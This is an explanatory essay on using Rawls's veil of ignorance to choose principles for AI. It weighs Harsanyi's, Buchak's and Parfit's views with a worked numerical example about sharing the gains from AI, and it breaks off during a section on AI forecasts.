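# What parties choosing AI principles behind a veil of ignorance should know

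## The veil of ignorance and the reasons for hiding a fact

The veil of ignorance is a thought experiment in political philosophy in which people choose the rules they will live under without knowing certain facts about themselves, such as whether they are rich or poor, so that nobody can pick rules to suit their own case. The American philosopher John Rawls made the idea famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), as part of a larger imagined situation he called the original position. Lawyers, economists and writers on artificial intelligence have since built their own versions. These differ mainly in how much the imagined choosers know, and hiding or revealing a single fact can change which rules they prefer.

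Anyone who uses a veil of ignorance to choose principles for AI must first decide what the choosers know. The choosers might or might not know how likely each of them is to end up badly off, what AI systems can do, or whether such systems could cause a catastrophe. They also might or might not know which generation they belong to, or whether they build the technology, use it or merely live alongside it. The person who sets up the thought experiment stipulates all of this, and the choosers have no say in it. Rawls gave reasons for his own stipulations, and those reasons also apply to facts he never considered.

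### Who chooses, and what they want

In the original position, free and equal people, whom Rawls calls the parties, agree on principles of justice for the society they will share. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, Rawls came to describe them as trustees, each looking after the interests of a citizen. A good trustee gets the best terms available for that citizen, without making concessions out of kindness to the other trustees or accepting a loss out of envy just to stop others having more.

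Rawls left kindness out of the parties' motives because he thought it would stop them from reaching a definite choice. Nobody can say whether a party should care half as much about strangers as about the person they represent, or a fifth as much. Ignorance takes the place of kindness, because a party who may turn out to occupy any position in society has to consider how a principle treats people in all of them.

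The parties do not know what they want out of life, so Rawls has them bargain over primary goods, all-purpose means that help with almost any plan of life. These are rights and liberties, powers and opportunities, income and wealth, and what Rawls calls the social bases of self-respect. "Powers" means the legal authority that comes with an office or profession. The social bases of self-respect are features of institutions, above all equal citizenship, that let people feel their plans are worth pursuing. The parties prefer more of these goods to less, regardless of how much anyone else has. Rawls later tied the list to three deeper interests: carrying out one's plan of life, being able to form and revise such a plan, and having a sense of justice good enough to cooperate with other people.

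With these wants, the parties choose from a list of the main conceptions of justice in the philosophical tradition, including a form of utilitarianism that favours whatever arrangement gives the highest average welfare. The principles they pick will govern the constitution, property law, the economy and the family, which Rawls collectively calls the basic structure of society. He argued that they would settle on two principles. The first guarantees equal basic liberties. The second requires fair equality of opportunity and allows economic inequalities only where they benefit the least advantaged as much as possible. That last clause is the difference principle, and whether the parties would choose it depends a good deal on what they know.

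Rawls thought that what imaginary trustees would agree to matters because a fair procedure makes its result fair. A coin toss before a football match is an example. Neither team deserves to kick off, so there is no right answer to compare the result with, and whatever a fair toss gives is fair. Rawls wanted the principles of justice chosen in the original position to be fair for the same reason. But an unfair procedure also makes its result unfair, and nothing later in the match corrects for a weighted coin.

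Ronald Dworkin, a legal philosopher, objected that a contract nobody made does not bind anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that Rawls meant the original position as a way of working out what people are already committed to, not as a source of new obligations. If each restriction on the parties expresses a conviction about fairness that a reader shares, then that reader has reason to accept the principles that follow, even without having agreed to a contract. This seems right, but it also means that a reader who sees no good reason for hiding some fact can reject whatever depended on hiding it.

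### What Rawls hides

Rawls divides knowledge into general facts, which the parties know, and particular facts, which they don't. General facts are widely accepted findings about people, societies and nature. Particular facts are about who the parties are, their own society and its history. The table follows the account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

| Subject | The parties do not know | The parties know |
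|---|---|---|
| Themselves | Their class, wealth, status, race, sex, talents, intelligence, strength, education and psychological quirks | That they need primary goods, and that they can reason about their own good and about justice |
| Their values | Their religion, their philosophical convictions and their idea of a good life | That they have some such idea and will want to pursue it |
| Their society | Its history, population, wealth, resources and religious institutions | That resources are moderately scarce, that altruism has limits, and that reasonable people disagree about religion and morality |
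| The world in general | | Accepted economics, psychology, political science, biology and other sciences |

Most readers quickly accept the first row. The second is harder to accept, because a person's values do not seem to be an accident of birth in the way that sex or inherited money is. Rawls hid values too, because parties who knew their religion could write principles that favoured it. He also thought that principles of justice should limit which aims people may pursue, and a principle chosen to serve those aims could hardly do that.

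The whole table rests on an idea of equality. Once the veil hides the particular facts, every party has the same information and the same interests, so no one has anything to bargain with. The veil leaves only what Rawls thought people have in common as citizens. A veil that hides this much is called thick, and thinner veils hide less.

### Why the veil has come to AI

The case for using the veil of ignorance to choose AI principles begins with moral disagreement. Gabriel (2020) argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that even someone who discovered the one true moral theory could not convince everyone else by evidence and argument, because reasonable people continue to hold different beliefs about value. Building AI on one moral doctrine would then impose it on people who reject it, and with a powerful technology that could lead to domination. Training the system on human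 behaviour does not avoid this problem, because somebody must first decide whose behaviour counts. Gabriel, who worked at the AI company DeepMind, therefore looked for a fair way to choose principles without moral agreement. He proposed the veil of ignorance as one of three candidates, alongside human rights and methods of voting or combining people's views.

Companies already have to answer this question. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) faced the same disagreement when they set out, in *Claude's Constitution*, the values that the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. They do not mention the veil. They accept that their approach is not fully neutral between moral views, and where it cannot be neutral they aim for judgements that "wide swaths of relevant stakeholders can feel reasonably comfortable with". That is a looser standard than Rawls's, because real stakeholders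 know who they are. Some will feel comfortable with a rule because it benefits them, whereas parties behind the veil could not favour a rule for that reason.

### Tests for a stipulation

Legal Theory Blog's *Legal Theory Lexicon* (2026) illustrates the choice of what to hide by having a reader decide who pays for the lawyers in a civil case. Each side could pay for its own, the state could pay for everybody, the loser could pay for both sides, or a losing defendant could pay for both sides while a losing plaintiff pays only for their own lawyer. The last rule looks unattractive to a reader who does not know whether they will be plaintiff or defendant, since they could end up as the defendant. But a reader who knows that they are rich may still like a system in which money buys the better lawyer. If their wealth is hidden too, they no longer have that reason to prefer it.

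The veil here hides only two facts, and the person using it had to choose which facts to hide. Four questions help with that choice, and each is based on something Rawls said in defence of his own veil.

- Tailoring: would knowing the fact let a party shape a principle to suit itself?
- Relevance: does the fact bear on which principle is better for everyone?
- Acceptance: is the fact accepted knowledge, or do informed people dispute it?
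- Decision: can the parties still reach a choice without it?

### Tailoring, and what went wrong in Locke's contract

Rawls's criticism of John Locke gives the clearest example of a fact that fails the tailoring test. Locke, writing in 1690, asked which governments people could have agreed to from a state of nature, a condition without government in which everyone begins with equal political rights. His contractors know everything about themselves that real people do, including their sex, race, religion, talents and property. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most of them would rationally give up their equal share of political power, because living under a government is worthwhile even on those terms. That majority includes all women, racial minorities, and every other man with too little property. The wealthy know they have the stronger bargaining position, which Rawls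 called their "threat advantage", and they use it. The result is a constitutional monarchy in which only a small class of propertied white men votes and holds office.

Everyone in the story starts out equal and consents to the agreement, but Rawls thinks the agreement is flawed because the parties know their own social positions. Behind the veil, any party might turn out to be a woman without property, so every party has strong reason to refuse a rule that reserves the vote for men with property.

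Rawls bars principles from containing proper names or descriptions rigged to pick out particular individuals, but that rule alone would not have been enough. A property qualification would satisfy the rule because it names nobody, yet the men who proposed it would still know that they met it. Hiding that knowledge keeps them from favoring themselves in ways that a rule about wording allows.

Some philosophers reject the diagnosis. Robert Nozick held that people have property rights before and independently of any society. On that view, an owner who bargains with full knowledge of their holdings is only using what is already theirs, and hiding those holdings behind a veil favors one side of the dispute over property from the start. The objection does not apply to sex or race, where hardly anyone would now defend Locke's outcome. It does have force for wealth, and a reader who shares Nozick's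 view of property will think the tailoring test proves less than Rawls supposed.

The test also rules out facts about society that can let a party tailor principles to itself indirectly. If the parties know that nine in ten citizens share one religion, each can bet that it belongs to the majority and choose principles that favour that religion, even without knowing its own faith. Rawls's veil prevents this by hiding the society's religious make-up as well as personal facts. The economist John Harsanyi proposed a thin veil that hides only which person one is, so it would let the parties calculate their chances of being in the majority.

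### Relevance depends on what the agreement is for

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that what makes an agreement fair depends on its purpose, and so do the facts that are relevant to it. An employer who wants a fair contract needs to know an applicant's skills, training, experience and reliability, and can consider them without being biased, but these facts should not affect who may vote.

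Rawls wanted standards of justice that hold across all societies, so the wealth and history of any one society were irrelevant. Principles for AI have a narrower purpose. A strict reading of Rawls would hide the existence of AI, because it is a historical fact, but the parties could not choose rules for a technology they had never heard of. Whoever sets up the experiment has to tell the parties some history, and then needs a reason for revealing that much and no more.

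Facts about consequences are the easiest to allow behind the veil. In the example of the lawyers' fees, a sensible choice depends on what each rule does. Making the loser pay might discourage bad lawsuits, or it might deter poor people from bringing good ones. Knowing which happens helps every party choose better and gives none an advantage, because no party knows whether it will sue or be sued.

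It is harder to decide whether the parties should know what people currently want. A utilitarian will say that nothing is more relevant, since justice consists in bringing about good consequences, and those come down to people's welfare. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls answers that people's desires form under the institutions the parties have to judge. Many people in a segregated society have racist preferences, and a law that gives every preference equal weight incorporates that racism. This can happen even if no party knows its own identity, so the tailoring test would miss it.

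Much the same worry applies to AI, because a survey of what users want from chatbots would partly measure wants that chatbot makers helped to create. Askell and colleagues warn that products built to hold people's attention can fail their users' long-term interests. The parties can still know how people come to depend on a product, since that is a general fact about psychology, but Rawls's argument rules out treating the resulting demand as a fixed target.

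### Accepted and disputed facts

Rawls lets the parties use relatively uncontroversial scientific findings, even if not everyone accepts them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes evolutionary theory because scientists accept it, even though religious fundamentalists object. It also includes the standard economic theory of supply and demand, though some economists might want to qualify that.

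One reason for caution is that the general facts given to the parties strongly affect which principles they choose. Parties who believe that high taxes ruin economies will choose differently from parties who believe that they do little harm. A person setting up the experiment who slips a contested claim in among the accepted ones can get almost any principle out, and the veil will make the result look impartial. A second reason is Rawls's condition that citizens must be able to know the principles, understand them and use them in argument, without relying on experts to apply them. A principle that rests on a forecast many informed people reject would leave those people living under a rule whose grounds they have cause to doubt.

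Rawls's parties know, as a general fact, that human judgement is limited, and that people who reason carefully and in good faith still come to different conclusions about matters of fact as well as religion. So when experts dispute a claim, the parties can be told that experts disagree and roughly how, as a middle course between revealing the claim and hiding it. The parties must then choose a principle they can live with whichever side proves right. Because experts disagree so much about AI, this will often be the honest course.

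### Whether the parties can still choose

Each fact hidden behind the veil leaves the parties with less to reason from, and several of Rawls's best-known critics think he hid too much. Michael Sandel and Alasdair MacIntyre argued that nobody can choose ethical principles without knowing their own deepest purposes, or what their community means to them. On this view, the parties know too little about themselves to have reasons at all. Amartya Sen argued that even if the parties can reason, they may find several principles reasonable and have no way to settle on one. A cruder objection, often raised alongside these two, is that real people could not psychologically manage to forget so much.

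The complaint about psychology is the easiest to answer, because the parties are artificial figures and nobody has to forget anything. A mathematician checking a proof easily ignores their own income and religion, which don't bear on the proof. A person reasoning behind the veil likewise declines to use certain facts as premises. Rawls said that anyone can enter the original position in this way at any time.

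The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers Sandel and MacIntyre by appealing to primary goods, which people need whatever their final purposes are. People can know that they will want physical safety and a society that is not in chaos before they know what those purposes are. A monk and a stockbroker both need freedom of conscience, legal rights and something to live on. The parties can choose rationally by comparing how well each principle secures such goods. Another version of Sandel's objection is that people care about what others receive as well as about their own share. Legal Theory Blog says this "misses the boat" as a criticism of Rawls. Citizens in Rawls's theory may have all kinds of loyalties and generous aims, but the parties leave those aims out of the bargaining and try to secure the means to pursue them.

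The same entry calls Sandel's objection irrelevant to most of lawyers' uses of the veil. The objection applies only when the veil hides people's values, and a litigant who does not know whether they will be plaintiff or defendant can still know their faith, their friends and what they live for. Someone applying the veil to AI could avoid the problem by leaving values in view, but then each party could favour an AI that shared its own beliefs, which Gabriel used the veil to prevent. For AI, the veil probably has to hide values, and the parties will have to choose on the basis of primary goods.

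Sen's objection holds up better. Primary goods give the parties a common measure, but not a way to weigh every good on the list against every other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges this limit in Rawls's own theory. His principles rank liberty above opportunity, and opportunity above further gains in wealth, but they contain no formula for resolving a conflict between two basic liberties. Reasonable people disagree about how to weigh free expression against personal security in a hate speech law, or against political equality in a cap on campaign spending, and a court or legislature has to decide.

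Many choices about AI involve a trade-off between two goods, and parties who want both may not agree on the balance. For example, a rule that makes a chatbot refuse dangerous questions protects some people's security but limits other people's access to information. More facts will sometimes help, such as how often answers to those questions lead to harm. Where they don't, the veil has ruled out the principles that favour one group but left more than one fair principle, and the parties have to choose among those by some other procedure, such as a vote.

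## Whether the parties know their odds of being badly off

Hiding people's own positions from them doesn't settle how much protection the worst-off get. People behind the veil of ignorance have a reason to look after the poor, because they might turn out to be poor themselves. But they may still know how many people hold each position, and so how likely they are to end up in a bad one. If the chance is small, they may sensibly accept it in return for something better.

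Economists call a choice one under risk when the person making it knows the probabilities of the outcomes, and one under uncertainty when the person does not. Harsanyi treated the parties' choice as one under risk and concluded that they would choose whatever gives the highest average welfare, while Rawls treated it as one under uncertainty and concluded that they would protect the people who are worst off.

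### Two rules for the gains from AI

A made-up example shows how much depends on whether the parties know their odds. A society of 100 people has to choose a rule for the gains from AI. Ten are developers, 60 are users, and 30 are affected non-users, who don't use AI but whose lives it changes, perhaps by taking over their work. Under Rule A, the firms that build AI keep the gains, and under Rule B they share them. The figures measure how good a life each position offers, and everyone in the same position fares equally well.

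| Position | Number of people | Rule A: firms keep the gains | Rule B: gains are shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 10 | 100 | 70 |
| Users | 60 | 70 | 60 |
| Affected non-users | 30 | 20 | 40 |
| Average | | 58 | 55 |
| Lowest | | 20 | 40 |

Under Rule B, each developer gets 30 points fewer than under Rule A, each user gets 10 fewer, and each non-user gets 20 more. No party knows which of the 100 people it will be.

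### How Harsanyi gets from ignorance to the average

The idea of choosing a society as if a lottery would decide one's place in it is older than Rawls's book. *Fundamental Utilitarianism and Intergenerational Equity with Extinction Discounting* (Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern, 2020) traces it to the economist William Vickrey in 1945 and to Harsanyi's papers of 1953 and 1955. *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Buchak, 2017) sets out the assumptions Harsanyi's argument needs.

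1. Each party wants to do as well as possible for itself and does not know who it will be.
2. Each party assumes an equal chance of being each person. With 100 people, that is 1 in 100 for each.
3. The parties agree on the utility of every outcome, meaning how good it is for the person who gets it. They judge a non-user's life by what it is worth to the non-user, with that person's tastes and needs.
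4. A rational party maximises expected utility. It multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome, adds up the results and picks the option with the highest total.

If there are n people and the utility of the first is u₁, of the second u₂ and so on, a party's expected utility is

(1/n)u₁ + (1/n)u₂ + … + (1/n)uₙ = (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)/n.

The right-hand side is the average utility of the society. A party who cares about nobody else will therefore rank the rules exactly as a utilitarian who wants the highest average welfare would. If the number of people is fixed, the rule with the highest average also has the highest total.

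For Rule A, the sum is 0.1 × 100 + 0.6 × 70 + 0.3 × 20 = 58. For Rule B, it is 0.1 × 70 + 0.6 × 60 + 0.3 × 40 = 55. The parties therefore choose Rule A, which leaves 30 people with 20 points.

Losing a sum of money usually hurts a poor person more than gaining the same sum helps a rich one. These figures are utilities, so they already account for that difference. Harsanyi's parties give a point of utility no extra weight when it goes to someone badly off.

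Expected utility does depend on how many people lose out. If there are still 10 developers, Rule A's lead shrinks as the number of non-users among the other 90 people rises. The rules tie at 40 non-users, and above that Rule B has the higher expected utility. A party who reasons as Harsanyi does therefore needs to know how many people AI will leave behind, because a wrong figure could lead them to choose the wrong rule.

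### Maximin and its three conditions

Rawls accepted that parties with an equal chance of being anyone would choose the principle of highest average utility, but he denied that they should assume such a chance. His parties are given no odds, and he argued that they should follow maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is best. A party using maximin chooses as if an enemy were going to assign its place in society. The worst outcome is 20 under Rule A and 40 under Rule B, so the party picks Rule B, and it would do so even if the society had only one non-user.

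Harsanyi replied that having no odds is itself a reason to treat the possibilities as equally likely, which decision theorists call the principle of insufficient reason. But the result can depend on what the parties count as a possibility. Suppose they know that there are three positions but not how many people hold each. With a one in three chance of each position, Rule A scores about 63 and Rule B about 57. If the parties split the non-users into two positions, those who have lost work and those who have lost something else, there are four equally likely positions and the rules tie at 52.5. If they split the non-users into three, Rule B wins by 50 to 46, although nobody's life has changed. Harsanyi avoids this problem by giving equal chances to persons rather than positions. But to work out their odds of being a non-user, the parties then need to know how many non-users there are, and Rawls's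 veil hides facts of that kind.

Maximin has an obvious weakness too, because following it everywhere would be absurd. Rawls himself gave an example. Suppose one lottery ticket pays either nothing or $100, and another pays either one cent or $1. Someone who follows maximin takes the second ticket, giving up a chance of $100 to be sure of a cent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this would make sense only in a special case, such as when the person needs that cent to stay alive.

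Rawls therefore recommended maximin only where three conditions hold:

1. The parties have no basis for estimating probabilities, or only a very insecure one.
2. Maximin selects an option whose worst outcome is acceptable, so the parties care relatively little about getting more than this guaranteed minimum.
3. The other options have possible outcomes that the parties could not accept.

Rawls thought that all three conditions held when the parties compared his two principles of justice with utilitarianism. The choice is final and sets the background for every later choice a person makes. His principles guarantee basic liberties, fair opportunities and an adequate minimum income. Under utilitarianism, people can lose any of these if the loss brings others a greater benefit. His main example was freedom of conscience. He said that someone who would gamble the right to practise their religion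 for a chance of more wealth does not take religious conviction seriously.

Critics often say this makes the parties unusually timid. Rawls answered that the parties don't know their own attitude to risk, and that a cautious choice can be rational for anyone when enough is at stake. People of every temperament buy home insurance. Even a keen gambler has reason to be careful, because someone who grows up in a repressive society may never get the chance to gamble.

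### What matters more than the odds

Rawls later said that the first condition plays only a minor role and that the second and third are crucial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy infers from this that parties with some knowledge of their odds might still do better to choose his principles than utilitarianism. If so, a party who knows that 30 people in 100 will be non-users could have good reason to refuse Rule A.

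Whether the third condition holds depends on what a life at 20 is like. It holds if people at 20 cannot feed their families or have no say in how they are governed. If 20 stands for a modest but secure life, the condition fails, and a party who turns down Rule A for fear of such a life is being too cautious. Anyone who uses the veil to choose AI principles should describe the worst position under each rule in some detail, because we cannot tell from a score alone whether the condition holds.

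If the parties care little about anything above 40, as the second condition says, the utilities in the table are wrong, because they count a rise from 40 to 70 as worth more than a rise from 20 to 40. Suppose each point above 40 is worth only a tenth of a point below it. A developer's 100 then counts as 46 and a user's 70 as 43, which gives Rule A an average of 36.4 and Rule B an average of 41.5. Expected utility now also favours Rule B, so the parties don't need maximin to choose it. The British moral philosopher Parfit (2002) recounts a general form of this objection, that under such assumptions Rawls's principles become the ones that make the average person as well off as possible. Rawls replied that such a view is not utilitarian by his definition. Parfit found this disappointing, because renaming a view does not provide an alternative to it.

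Rawls used maximin mainly to defend equal liberties and fair opportunity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, maximin is not a rational strategy, even in the original position, when the alternative is to maximise average utility after guaranteeing liberties, opportunities and a social minimum. A rule about AI surveillance or AI in elections could put basic liberties at stake, but if a rule about profits does not, Rule B needs an argument other than maximin.

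One of Rawls's arguments appeals to what he called the strains of commitment. The parties must choose principles that they can expect to support once they find out who they are. Under Rule A, a non-user would have to accept 20 points willingly, knowing that sharing would have given them 40 and still left developers with 70. Rawls thought it unrealistic to expect people to give up their prospects so that those already ahead could have more. This argument works just as well when the parties know the odds, since a non-user has to live at 20 however unlikely that position was. It does depend on an assumption about human psychology, and some utilitarians answer that a good education could teach people to accept sacrifices for the general welfare, much as believers have accepted them for their religion.

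Parfit illustrates how extreme maximin can be with a hospital that has scarce resources. It can let one patient, Green, live to 25 and a thousand others live to 80, or let Green live to 26 and the others to 30. Maximin favours the second option, which takes 50 years from each of a thousand people to give Green one more. Rawls agreed that this would be wrong, and restricted maximin to the basic structure of society. An AI rule for sharing out hospital beds is much narrower in scope, so even a follower of Rawls should hesitate to use maximin there.

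The result of maximin also depends on whether the parties compare groups or individuals. Rawls usually compared broad groups, such as people who earn less than an average unskilled worker. Parfit objects that the argument for maximin supports looking at the very worst-off individuals instead. In the example, suppose the non-users average 20 under Rule A and 40 under Rule B, but the worst-off of the 30 non-users would have 10 under Rule A and 5 under Rule B. Maximin applied to individuals then favors Rule A, even though Rule B is much better for non-users as a group.

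### Buchak's middle position

The philosopher Lara Buchak keeps Harsanyi's equal chances and shared utilities but drops expected utility. She argues that a rational person may give worse outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would suggest, without ignoring the better ones.

To apply Buchak's method, a party starts with the lowest level that a rule guarantees, which counts in full because everyone gets it. The party then adds each improvement on that level, weighted by r(p), where p is the proportion of people who receive the improvement and r is what Buchak calls the risk function. If r(p) equals p, the method gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) equals p squared, the method discounts improvements relative to expected utility, and discounts them more the fewer people they reach. The table works through the two rules with p squared.

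| Improvement | Share of people who receive it | Weight | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest level | 100% | 1 | 20 × 1 = 20 | 40 × 1 = 40 |
| Extra for users and developers | 70% | 0.49 | 50 × 0.49 = 24.5 | 20 × 0.49 = 9.8 |
| Further extra for developers | 10% | 0.01 | 30 × 0.01 = 0.3 | 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 |
| Total | | | 44.8 | 49.9 |

Rule B wins, even though the parties know the odds exactly. The developers' last 30 points under Rule A add almost nothing because only a tenth of the population gets them. The same weights avoid Parfit's problem about Green. If the measure is years of life, letting the thousand others live to 80 scores about 80, while giving Green her extra year scores about 30.

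Squaring p is only an illustration. Rule A would still be slightly ahead with an exponent of 1.2 and slightly behind with 1.3. A little extra caution is enough to change the result here because the averages were close.

Buchak bases her case for cautious parties on how people choose for others. Suppose an acquaintance has a painful shoulder, and the cause is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm but make a pulled muscle agonizing. Ice would do nothing for a spasm and help a pulled muscle slightly. You might try heat on your own shoulder, but Buchak thinks you should choose ice for someone whose attitude to risk you don't know, because you may not expose people to risks they might reasonably refuse. She concludes that parties behind the veil should have the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. That excludes both the caution of a person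 who never leaves home for fear of a car accident and maximin.

Buchak argues against maximin on the grounds that better-off people are owed a justification too. They can easily accept losing 10 points so that worse-off people gain 20, but they may not be able to accept losing 2,000 so that worse-off people gain 10. Her view, which she calls relative prioritarianism, gives the worse-off a stronger claim than the better-off, but not the only one.

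Rawls complained that utilitarians treat a society as if it were one person, who can accept pain now for pleasure later. Harsanyi's and Buchak's methods both invite this complaint because they turn a choice between people into a single person's gamble. Buchak answers that individuals may take whatever risks they like with their own lives, but nobody may trade one person's welfare for another's because of a taste for risk. In *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, Weithman (2025) rejects both the equal-chance assumption and the hypothesis about risk on which her defence depends.

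Buchak's use of the veil faces another difficulty when a rule's results are uncertain, as any AI rule's would be. Nebel argues in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* that it then leads to choices that every rational individual would oppose, and to some that are certain to produce a worse distribution. This is a serious problem for a theory meant to start from what individuals would choose. Someone who wants moderate priority for the worst-off could avoid it by defending that priority directly, without deriving it from the parties' attitude to risk.

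### Rejecting the difference principle without any odds

Much of the argument about Rawls concerns whether he may hide the odds from the parties. Gustafsson (2018), in *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance*, argues that the parties would reject the difference principle even if Rawls may hide them. He says that in some cases the parties can see, without knowing anything about their chances of being a particular person, that adopting the principle is in no party's individual interest.

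A lottery shows how such a case can arise. Under one policy, all 100 people get 50. Under the other, a random draw picks one person to get 49, and everybody else gets 90. If the difference principle applies to the final results, it favours the first policy, because the worst-off person gets 50 instead of 49. But the second policy gives each person a 99 per cent chance of 90. A party can know this without knowing the odds of being anyone in particular, because the draw treats everyone alike. Some uses of AI could be similar. A diagnostic system might improve care for nearly every patient but make a harmful mistake in one case in a hundred, and nobody could tell beforehand which patient it would harm.

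Defenders of Rawls could apply the difference principle to people's prospects before the draw, which would favour the second policy. In *On Choosing the Difference Principle Behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Chung (2021) explains that Gustafsson also attacks that version, using examples in which each version gives counterintuitive results. Chung calls the examples contrived and argues that they don't show what the parties would choose.

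Motchoulski and Smolenski (2019), in *Principles of Collective Choice and Constraints of Fairness*, object that Gustafsson treats a choice for a whole society as though it were one individual's choice. They think this assumes the utilitarian reasoning that the original position was supposed to test. How much their reply helps in the lottery depends on how much the unlucky person loses. With 49 points, that person is barely worse off than under equality and has little to complain of. If they were left with 5, their earlier good chance of 90 would be a much weaker answer to their complaint. A guaranteed minimum would rule out the second lottery and allow the first, which the strict difference principle cannot do if it looks only at final results.

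### Parfit's charge that equal odds are already fair

Rawls wrote that there seem to be no objective grounds for assuming that the parties have an equal chance of being anybody. Parfit replies that this treats the veil as a real place whose features Rawls had discovered. Rawls invented the veil and could just as easily have told the parties that they had an equal chance, so he needs a reason for telling them that they had no odds.

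Parfit, following Thomas Nagel, thinks that impartiality cannot be Rawls's reason for keeping the parties from knowing their odds. A party that knows it has an equal chance of being each of 100 people is just as unable to favour itself as one that doesn't know its odds. Rawls might say instead that equal odds lead to utilitarianism, which conflicts with people's firm convictions about justice. But then he would be using those convictions to choose the veil and could not also use the veil to support them. Rawls acknowledged in his last book that this stipulation needed more defence, and Parfit notes that he did not provide it.

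Rawls could also claim to start the parties with no information and add only what they need to make a choice. According to the handout *Derek Parfit's objections to John Rawls*, Parfit answered that Rawls does not follow this method consistently. Parfit would start with everything the parties truly believe and remove only what causes a problem, so anyone who wants to hide the odds has to show what problem knowing them causes.

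On the tailoring test, Parfit has a good case. A party who knows that 60 of the 100 people are users has some reason to please users, which resembles the earlier worry about parties who bet on belonging to a religious majority. But that party gives every person, user or not, the same weight of 1 in 100, which is what impartiality means to a utilitarian. Rawls meant something more demanding, that each person should be able to accept the terms, including someone in the smallest and poorest group. Equal odds are enough if fairness means only equal weight, but not if it means that everyone can accept the terms, which hiding the odds does not guarantee either.

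The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives another reply, based on the case of racist preferences in a segregated society. Under Harsanyi's thin veil, the parties know what everyone wants as well as the odds, so they take such desires as given. In the three-rule example, part of the 70 points that users get under Rule A might come from products that encourage dependence and then satisfy it, in which case the average of 58 would count a harm as a benefit.

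The number of people in each position can depend on existing institutions too. There may be 30 non-users because AI services are expensive, or because schools in some places never taught people to use them. Rule B might fund both access and training, leaving only 15 non-users. If the parties treated today's numbers as fixed, they would judge Rule B by conditions that it would change, so they should have a separate estimate for each rule.

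This is a good argument against the thin veil as a whole, but it only partly answers Parfit. Someone can hide people's desires from the parties, measure each position in primary goods such as income and legal rights, and still tell the parties that they have an equal chance of being each person. Rawls's argument about prejudice gives no reason to object to such a veil.

Equal odds also don't give utilitarians an independent proof of their view. Parfit (2012), in *Another Defence of the Priority View*, says that utilitarianism is roughly self-interested rationality plus impartiality, so an argument that starts from those two ideas was always likely to lead to utilitarianism. He imagines imposing a great burden on one person to give small benefits to many others who are much better off. Telling that person they would have agreed to this if they had had an equal chance of being anyone would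 be a poor defence. A non-user living on 20 points under Rule A could object to the same defence, since they never actually had a chance of being a developer.

Nobody knows the exact odds for AI, which is a more practical reason not to give them to the parties. Suppose informed estimates of the number of non-users ranged from 20 to 60 in 100, with 10 developers throughout. Rule A's average would be 6 points higher than Rule B's on the lowest estimate and 6 points lower on the highest. The parties could know this range without knowing which figure was right. Those who wanted to maximise expected utility would have to decide how much to trust each estimate, and reasonable people would disagree about that. A party who wanted mainly to avoid a life at 20 points could choose Rule B without settling the disagreement.

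## Whether the parties know what AI can do

How many people AI leaves behind depends partly on how capable it becomes. The example has so far assumed that AI is very capable, because a developer could reach 100 points while a non-user fell to 20 only if AI were powerful enough to make some people rich and take other people's work. Whoever sets up the experiment has to decide whether to tell the parties that AI is this powerful, and the wrong decision could lead the parties to choose the wrong rule.

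### Gabriel's case for describing the technology

When Gabriel proposed the veil for AI, he added that the parties would need a clearer picture of the technology. In 2020 people meant very different things by advanced AI. Some imagined a personal assistant for each individual, some a service that a corporation owned and sold to consumers, and others a system that did public work in education, healthcare and welfare. Gabriel thought the parties would probably choose different principles for each, just as people would for individuals, corporations and states.

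An assistant that helps its owner sell a car can push for the highest price and keep quiet about the lowest offer the owner would accept, but a system that awards welfare payments should not push one claimant's case over another's.

The parties would also need to know how much AI does without direction. People who picture a personal assistant usually think of a tool, but reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, produces systems with more freedom in how they solve a problem. A rule that holds the user responsible for every result suits a tool much better than it suits a system that finds its own methods.

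Gabriel thought it a virtue of the veil that the parties' choice of principles depends on the type of AI. He was right, but this also means that the principles can be no better than the description of AI the parties receive. Since nobody could say which type would arrive, he looked for principles the parties might accept for every type, and suggested four.

- AI should be safe, with a low risk of accidents and misuse.
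- AI should not do things that benefit nobody.
- People should have opportunities to control AI. Gabriel put this one more tentatively. Control helps with safety, and the parties also know that they will have lives of their own to lead.
- The gap between those who gain from AI and those who lose should not be large. A strong version requires AI to bring the greatest benefit to the least well off, which for a global technology means the poorest people in the world.

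The first two principles are easy to accept because no party wants an unsafe system or an act that helps nobody. The parties disagree about how much usefulness to give up for safety. Human control is harder to settle without knowing what AI can do. A party might insist that a doctor approve every diagnosis if AI were slightly worse than doctors, but reconsider if the doctors' corrections mostly introduced mistakes. The principle about gaps depends on AI's capability more than the others do, as the example will show.

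### General and particular facts about AI

A statement about what AI can do may mix general facts with particular ones. "If a machine does office work for less than a clerk's wage, clerks' wages will fall" is a general claim about economies, and economists can argue about it without knowing whether anyone has built the machine. The machine's existence would be a particular fact about one society at one time.

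Telling the parties what AI can do would not help any of them favour themselves. A party who doesn't know whether they will be a programmer gains no advantage from learning that AI can write software. The information is also plainly relevant. Whether it passes the test of acceptance depends on whether it concerns present or future AI. Engineers can test today's systems, and most informed people will accept the results, but claims about what AI will do in ten years are forecasts.

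Whether the parties should know what AI can do depends largely on how long the principle has to last. A rule for one product, which the company will review next year, can take today's capabilities as given, and parties who didn't know them would only choose worse. Principles for sharing the gains from AI over several decades need a more durable basis than today's capabilities.

### How forecasts of AI have failed

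Anyone who tells the parties what AI will be able to do has to rely on a forecast, and recent forecasts have been poor. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

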